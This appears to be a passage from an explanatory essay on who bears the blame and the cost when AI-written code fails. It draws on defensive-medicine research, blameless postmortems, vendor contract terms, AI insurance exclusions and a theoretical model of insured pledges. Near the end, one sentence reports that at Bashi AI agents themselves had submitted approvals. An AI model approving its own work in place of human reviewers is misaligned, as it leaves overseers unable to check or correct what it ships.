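*Defensive medicine* is treatment that doctors give or withhold mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Its extent is hard to measure because almost every American patient can sue. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied an exception, the US military health system. At the time, active-duty personnel could not sue over careless treatment at a military hospital, but their families could, and everyone could sue a civilian hospital.

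| Patient | At a military hospital | At a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Military hospitals may treat all patients differently from civilian hospitals, so Frakes and Gruber used patients who were not on active duty to measure that difference. If military hospitals spent 10% less than civilian ones on family members and 15% less on active-duty patients, the extra five percentage points would be the estimated effect of immunity from lawsuits. They also used the closure of hospitals on some bases, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

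Frakes and Gruber focused on hospital inpatients in the US Military Health System, which covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. With both methods they used, they found that patients who could not sue received about 5% less care, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). These patients had 22% less diagnostic testing, and the study found no evidence that they were more likely to die or return to hospital. In the published version, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber call the 5% estimate "suggestive evidence".

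Military doctors are more likely than others to be on a salary, so they may gain less from ordering tests. Active-duty patients are also healthier than most people. Deaths and readmissions are rather crude measures and could miss a diagnosis that came a few months late. *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview that discusses the findings, describes defensive medicine as real but its effect on total US health spending as limited.

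Fear of a lawsuit doesn't always lead to more treatment. MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* describes a study of births within one health system, where caesareans were about 4% more common at military hospitals than at civilian ones. Gruber concludes that doctors delivering babies protect themselves by intervening slightly less. As with the tennis officials, the threat of blame changed which mistakes people tried to avoid.

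These results are evidence against adding more blame to a job that already carries a lot of it. They don't show that doctors would be careful with nothing at stake, because doctors whom patients can't sue can still lose their jobs or licences. The mock-juror studies of radiologists suggest that AI may increase the pressure to order tests. The payments engineer can't respond to blame with extra checks, as these doctors did, because her quota leaves her no time for them.

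### Learning without punishing

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up a confidential system for reporting such near misses. NASA runs it and removes names from the reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. In effect, the FAA gives up some punishment in exchange for information that only the people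 involved have. The number of accidents this has prevented is hard to estimate, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

The payments company lacks this kind of information. Its engineers know that ten minutes is too short, but one who says so admits to approving code she hasn't properly checked. If she could report it without being punished, the company might learn about the problem with the quota before the weekend of double charges.

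Some software companies use a similar method, called a *blameless postmortem*, after failures. The team writes down what happened and when, assumes that people acted reasonably given what they knew, and agrees on changes to prevent a repeat. Engineers at the online marketplace Etsy and at Google helped popularise the practice. In a postmortem on the double charges, the team would ask the engineer why approving the change seemed reasonable, and her answer would quickly lead them to the quota.

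The obvious objection is that this excuses carelessness. People may take less care if they know that mistakes have no consequences for them, which is another case of moral hazard. Customers who lost money may also feel that somebody should be held responsible.

Defenders reply that they don't propose to excuse everything. In safety work, a *just culture* is one that protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are reckless. A widely used version, associated with the safety consultant David Marx, separates three kinds of conduct:

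- An error is an unintended slip, such as misreading a line of code. Managers should support the person and fix whatever made the slip likely.
- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person doesn't recognise or wrongly thinks is justified. Managers should coach the person and remove the reasons for taking the shortcut.
- Recklessness is consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk, and it deserves punishment.

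The distinction depends on what people knew and chose, not on how much damage followed. This is consistent with Holmström's result that a penalty shouldn't grow with harm the person could not influence. It also answers much of the moral-hazard objection, because the threat of punishment can deter deliberate choices more easily than slips.

Investigators often add a *substitution test*, asking whether a similarly trained person in the same position would probably have done the same. Most engineers with 48 changes to approve in a day would have spent about ten minutes on this one, so the payments engineer passes. She might not have passed if she had approved it unread and spent the time on something else. The test is weaker when a whole team has become careless, because each member can show that the others would have done the same.

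The manager's conduct needs the same examination. If he thought ten minutes was enough, the quota was at-risk behaviour, and the company should correct it. If several engineers had told him that they couldn't check payment code in that time and he kept the quota anyway, he was closer to reckless. A blameless postmortem could miss this if its only finding is that "the process" allowed too little time. To be useful, it should also record who set the quota and who now has to change it, even if nobody is punished.

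The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has long argued that the line between error and recklessness is a matter of judgment, so the important question is who draws it. Risks look more obvious after a bad outcome than they did before. If the manager runs the inquiry, he also has a reason to call the engineer's approval reckless and his own quota a reasonable mistake, so someone from outside the team should decide.

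### What a meaningful sign-off requires

Approval means more than a name on a record when the person giving it has control over the work, enough time, the power to refuse and a personal stake. North Carolina's rule for engineers covers all four in some form, while the payments engineer has only a personal stake.

| Condition | The payments engineer now | A change that would provide it |
|---|---|---|
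| Control over the work | Sees the code when it is finished | She specifies what must happen when the bank is slow before the agent starts |
| Time | Ten minutes | About an hour for changes to payment code |
| Power to refuse | Can reject a change but then misses her quota | Rejections don't count against her, and anyone who overrules her signs instead |
| A personal stake | Her reputation and perhaps her job | She answers for skipping checks, not for every bug |

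The payments engineer can have control without writing the code herself. NSPE's ethics board compares using AI to giving an intern a problem, where the engineer sets the constraints first and questions the result afterwards. If she had to write down in advance how the software should handle a slow bank, she would have something specific to test and would be less likely to accept whatever the agent had assumed.

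Of these conditions, giving her enough time would cost the company the most. The best review length in the model is 64 minutes per change, which would let her approve seven changes in an eight-hour day instead of 48. The company would need about six more engineers to keep up its present pace, or it could save the long reviews for code that moves money. Amazon made a similar choice after its outages, applying its stricter approval rules to important systems.

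The power to refuse has to include protection from being punished for refusing. A licensed engineer who won't seal a plan can point to a rule that binds every other engineer the manager might ask. The payments engineer has no such rule, and her manager could give the change to a colleague who would review it more quickly. A written company rule that nobody may approve payment code they haven't had time to test would give her some of the same protection.

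She should be given a stake only after the other three conditions are met, because otherwise it makes her a moral crumple zone. Her stake then gives her a reason to use the hour well, and it doesn't have to be large. In the review model, someone who bears about 7% of the loss will use all of a ten-minute review, and the studies of auditors and doctors give little reason to think that professionals who are already accountable improve much under more pressure.

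The conditions also apply to the manager, who already has control, time and the power to refuse but little stake in what goes wrong. If the company keeps the ten-minute limit because it decides that speed is worth the risk, it should record him as the person who accepted that risk. The engineer's entry could then state only that she read the change for ten minutes and found nothing wrong.

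## Contracts and insurance for AI failures

The payments company has to cover the loss, whoever there takes the blame. Suppose the double charges cost it $2 million: $400,000 to compensate customers for overdraft fees and similar losses, $400,000 for emergency repairs and extra support staff, and $1.2 million in lost profit from customers who leave. The duplicate payments aren't part of the loss, because the company received that money and only has to give it back. It can try to recover some of the $2 million from the vendor of the coding agent or from an insurer.

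### What AI vendors promise

Vendors' standard contracts leave most of the loss from an AI failure with the deployer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the deployer has to judge whether the AI's output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has similar terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No promise that output is accurate, complete or free of errors | No promise that output is accurate, only that the service will broadly match its documentation |
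| Indirect losses, such as lost profit | Vendor doesn't pay | Vendor doesn't pay, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Most the vendor pays | The deployer's fees for the previous 12 months | The same, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Lawsuits by outsiders that the vendor covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |

These limits apply only as far as the law allows. Anthropic's cap covers claims for negligence and defective products, even if the damage was foreseeable. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a version of the OpenAI agreement dated January 2026 that still excludes indirect losses. The site's machine-written summary also includes the 12-month cap.

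The last row describes an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the cost if an outsider sues. Google Cloud offers a similar one for its generative AI products, covering intellectual property claims such as copyright. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity doesn't apply to output that the deployer has modified or combined with other companies' products. Read literally, this excludes most AI-written code, because code usually has to be combined with other software to be useful. None of these indemnities covers a claim for overdraft fees.

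Under the May 2025 agreement, the deployer indemnifies OpenAI against third-party claims related to the deployer's applications or content. If a double-charged customer sued OpenAI, the payments company might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages.

OpenAI's November 2026 terms also make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf and for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Ten minutes spent reviewing a change to payment code would arguably fall short. But OpenAI has little financial reason to check whether oversight was adequate, because the deployer bears nearly all of the loss either way.

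### What the deployer is left with

Suppose the payments company pays its vendor $60,000 a year on terms like these. The exclusion of indirect losses removes the $1.2 million in lost profit from its claim, and the cap reduces the remaining $800,000 to $60,000. The company bears the other $1.94 million, or 97% of the loss. Even the $60,000 is uncertain, because the company has to show that the vendor broke a promise or was legally at fault, and the vendor never promised correct code.

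The vendor's share is therefore 3%, which in the review model is too small to make anyone check. But a vendor has other reasons to be careful, since it could lose the client, and a fault that hit a thousand such clients could cost it $60 million.

There is a reasonable case for capping the vendor's liability. The vendor charges the same fee whether a client uses the agent for internal reports or for payment code, and can't see how carefully the client reviews the results. If one client in fifty lost $2 million each year, full compensation would cost the vendor an average of $40,000 per client, two-thirds of the fee. Through their fees, clients who used the agent cautiously would be paying for the losses of those who didn't. This argument is weaker for failures that only the vendor can prevent, such as an update that switches off a safeguard.

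A company that builds an agent on another company's model may be able to limit what it owes its clients, but what it can claim from the model's supplier may be limited too. Anthropic requires businesses that build on its models to warn their users to check factual claims independently, so the duty to check passes down to the end user along with the loss.

### Policies that exclude AI

Companies buy several kinds of liability insurance. *Commercial general liability* insurance mainly covers injuries and damaged property, along with some other harms such as libel. *Errors and omissions* insurance covers clients' losses from faulty professional work. Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, and insurers paid for AI-related losses because the wording didn't exclude them. Insurance coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026).

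That began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office introduced three *endorsements*, which are optional changes that an insurer can add to a policy. The office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability policies are based. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of the endorsements.

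| Form | Harm it excludes when generative AI is involved | A claim it might rule out |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" | Any of the claims below |
| CG 40 48 | "Personal and advertising injury" only | A company's chatbot libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and finished work | AI-written code makes an insulin pump give a dose twice |

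The forms are very short. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, has one sentence that removes coverage and another that defines generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition covers any trained system that can create content, such as code.

None of this matters much to the payments company, because general liability insurance rarely covers purely financial losses. Its errors and omissions policy is more relevant, and some insurers have written their own AI exclusions for that type of policy. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for errors and omissions policies and for policies that protect directors. According to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse, it applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any actual or alleged use of AI. Insurance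 Journal reports that it also excludes claims about the insured company's policies and procedures for AI, which would probably include a claim that the manager's quota was careless.

The Verisk endorsements use the phrase "arising out of", so a policy with one of them may pay nothing if AI caused the failure. If an engineer's careless approval caused it, the company can at least argue that the policy should pay. The company would therefore have a financial motive to call the failure human error, whatever its own inquiry found. It is unclear whether arguing for coverage on that basis would work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret these exclusions.

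### How many policies have changed

Nobody seems to know how many policies now exclude AI. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the endorsements, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication.

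By November, trade journalists were describing rapid change in insurance coverage for AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, interviews Erin Kenneally, who says insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they write it in. Her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risks, so it benefits from a sense of urgency. In September, however, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a report that found most insurers still silent on AI. These accounts may all be right, because exclusions can spread quickly and still be in a minority of policies.

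An exclusion isn't necessarily bad for safety, because a deployer that knows it is uninsured and can pay for its own failures has a strong reason to check its AI's work. The danger is greater if the deployer wrongly believes it is insured, since it may relax its checks and then have to bear the loss. A start-up with few assets may be careless whether or not it is insured, and without insurance its victims may get nothing.

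Insurers also have commercial reasons to keep some cover. McMullin points out that broad exclusions make a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses AI, and expects some insurers to charge extra for the risk instead. Lam argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, since an underwriter who couldn't exclude AI might refuse the customer altogether. The law firm Jones Day thinks other policies, such as cyber or property insurance, may cover income lost when an AI failure interrupts a business, but this wouldn't help the payments company because it never stopped trading.

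### Policies that cover AI

Some British insurers now explicitly cover AI failures in their main commercial policies, while American insurers still concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. The law firm Fenwick also finds exclusions more common. It compares the change to cyber insurance, where insurers first covered hacking unintentionally, then excluded it, and later sold separate policies for it.

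Bauer (2026) reports in *Insuring the Fallback* that AI liability cover with limits "in the eight figures", meaning at least $10 million, appeared during 2025 and 2026. These are aggregate limits, which cap the total of an organisation's claims, so five losses of $2 million would use up a $10 million limit.

An insurer may pay only part of a loss even when the loss is below the policy's limit. Suppose the payments company had a $10 million AI policy that excluded lost profit and carried a *deductible* of $250,000, the part of each loss that the company pays itself. After the vendor paid its $60,000, the company would have $740,000 of insured losses, and the insurer would pay $490,000.

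| Who pays | With the AI policy | With AI excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Insurer | $490,000 | $0 |
| Payments company | $1,450,000 | $1,940,000 |

In both columns, the company bears the most expensive part of the failure, the loss of customers, so it has a reason to be careful even when insured. An owner would feel this loss more than a manager who expected to change jobs before the customers left.

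### Keeping insured companies careful

In the review model, insurance can make a company less careful. Suppose an insurer charges a flat premium and pays everything above $5,000 whenever a $50,000 defect reaches customers. The company bears only 10% of the loss, so its optimal review time falls from 64 minutes to 18. The expected loss per change rises from $40 to $400, of which the insurer pays $360. The insurer must charge at least $360 per change to stay in business, so the company ends up paying for the losses from its shorter reviews through its premium.

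The company would be better off if it could commit to the longer review. The insurer's expected claims would drop to $36 per change, so it could lower the premium by $324, while the extra review time would cost only $92. But once the insurer has lowered the premium, the company can save about $56 per change by going back to 18 minutes, so the insurer has to check. If it inspected one change in ten, it would have to charge the company more than $560 for each short review it found, by the same arithmetic that applies to audits of delegated underwriting.

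With a larger deductible, the insurer doesn't need to inspect the company. If the deductible were $25,000, the company would bear half the loss and review for 51 minutes, but it would have much less protection. A deductible works like Holmström's fixed penalty per accident, so it suits a company that can't limit the damage from a failure. It works less well when the company can limit the damage, because once the loss exceeds the deductible, the company saves nothing on covered losses by containing the failure.

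Insurers can also raise a company's premium after a claim without knowing how the company reviews code. But the increase comes after the damage, and even a careless company may go years without a claim if its failures are rare and large.

### Bauer's model of a firm that pledges to pay

Bauer examines how insurance affects a professional firm's promise to its clients. The firm, perhaps a radiology practice, uses AI and relies on its staff to catch the AI's errors. Clients can't tell from a report whether the staff are competent, because AI makes every report fluent. So the firm promises to pay a fixed sum whenever its staff miss an AI error and the client can prove it.

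The pledge is informative because it costs a competent firm less than a weak one. In Bauer's illustration, the AI fails on a quarter of jobs, and clients can prove 60% of the errors that get through. Competent staff catch about 84% of the AI's errors and weak staff about 17%. A pledge of $1,000 a job costs the competent firm about $24 a job on average and the weak firm about $124.

Clients will pay extra for a firm whose pledge they believe, and more so when more is at stake. On small jobs the extra fee doesn't cover even the competent firm's costs, so nobody makes the pledge. On very valuable jobs the fee is high enough to make the pledge worthwhile for the weak firm too. On jobs in between, only the competent firm finds it worthwhile, so clients can trust the pledge.

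Insurance can shrink the difference in cost that creates this range. If an insurer covers 90% of the pledge and charges both firms the same premium, the difference falls to a tenth of its original size. The insurer can restore it by auditing evidence such as training records, staffing rosters and drills in handling AI errors, then charging the weak firm more.

Let *W* be the capital the firm sets aside for its pledge, and *K* the capital the insurer commits. The *loading*, λ, is what the insurer adds to expected claims to cover its own costs and profit, as a fraction of those claims. *q* is the probability that an audit reveals which kind of firm it is. Together the two can honour a pledge of at most W + K, with the firm paying *W* of it and the insurer *K*. The firm's own part always costs a weak firm more. The insurer's part does so only when the audit succeeds, and then by a factor of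 1 + λ, since the weak firm pays the loading on its extra claims as well. Bauer proves that the width of the range is at most proportional to

W + (1 + λ)qK

and that no other division of the pledge does better. With W = 1 and λ = 0.2, in millions of dollars, the formula gives these values:

| Audit precision | Insurer commits 10 | Insurer commits 20 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 (no audit) | 1 | 1 |
| q = 0.5 | 7 | 13 |
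| q = 1 (always right) | 13 | 25 |

Without an audit, doubling the insurer's capital does not widen the range of jobs. It may shift the range towards more valuable jobs, because a competent firm that pays the average premium for its profession is subsidising weaker firms, and small jobs no longer cover that cost. On this account, a client can learn little about a firm from its $10 million AI policy unless the insurer has examined how the firm works.

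Insurance also creates moral hazard in the model, because the more of the pledge a firm insures, the less it gains from keeping its staff skilled enough to catch errors. Auditing removes the subsidy to weak firms but not the loading. If clients learn the audit's results, they can rely on those instead, which makes the pledge less useful.

These results are entirely theoretical, and the model's numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. Bauer works for Aegis Compliance and Strategies, a consultancy in Tallinn, and the model builds on four of Bauer's companion papers. Bauer also shows that even in a market where the pledge could work, it may end up that nobody offers it.

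### Will insurers inspect AI use?

Ben-Shahar and Logue, whose work Bauer cites, argue that insurers reduce moral hazard through underwriting, pricing and advice on preventing losses, and that governments can usefully leave some regulation to them. This has some appeal in the payments case, because an insurer with its own money at stake would have less reason than the manager to overlook the quota, and could discover the 48 approvals a day by checking the staffing records.

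In Bauer's model, an insurer acting alone buys no audit, because the audit costs money and mainly shows that competent firms have been paying too much. But this result depends on an unusual feature of the model. When the pledge works, weak firms don't make it, so the insurer has none to catch. Real insurers do get careless customers, and a competitor could win over the careful ones by auditing them and charging less. Bauer's more general point seems sounder. Insurers will probably inspect too little, because some of the benefit of an audit goes to the firm's clients, who don't pay the insurer for it.

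Insurers also have little data showing what to look for. Lyons calls pricing AI risks with so little loss history a genuine underwriting problem. Insurance Journal reports that AI lawsuits in a study by the insurance broker Gallagher rose 137% from 2024 to 2025. However, McMullin says most AI litigation so far has concerned issues like intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so it shows little about what faulty AI-written work costs. Existing checklists may not help much either. Kenneally told Hinton that standard cybersecurity controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a product to sell, but the figure is plausible for failures like the double charges, which involved no intruder.

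Losses that occur together are a harder problem for insurers than missing data. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $2 million. If the failures are independent, claims average $20 million a year and exceed $40 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 companies use the same coding agent and fail together, claims still average $20 million a year, but the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion of claims in the other. Lyons gives the smaller example of a badly adjusted AI vision system on a production line, which could pass a run of defective goods and lead to thousands of identical claims.

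Insurers can respond without inspecting anything, by excluding AI or keeping limits low. But inspection could be especially valuable against a shared fault, because each company's reviewers have a chance to stop it. In the review model, a defect that an agent wrote for all 1,000 companies would get past reviewers at about 607 of them if reviews took ten minutes, and at about 40 if they took 64 minutes. The longer reviews would reduce the insurer's bill from $1.2 billion to $80 million. The real difference would be smaller if reviewers tended to miss the same things, or if they all used the same AI model to help them check. Bauer warns that an insurer's own audit would have the same blind spots if it ran on the model that had produced the work.

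There seem to be no published figures on how often insurers inspect how their customers check AI output. According to Bauer, insurers usually price professional liability by class of business and adjust for the customer's record. Bauer proposes comparing firms whose insurers examine human review with firms whose insurers look only at revenue and past claims, but has not run the study. Bauer also cites research by Holzapfel and colleagues, which finds that insurers adopt a monitoring technology only once it is accurate enough, and that this explains why insurance priced on customers' behaviour has spread slowly.

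An insurer that relied on approval records would have found nothing wrong at Bashi AI, even though agents had submitted approvals. It would learn more by asking a few reviewers how many changes they approve in a day and what happens if they refuse one. It could ask these questions without any loss history, before agreeing to cover AI-written payment code.
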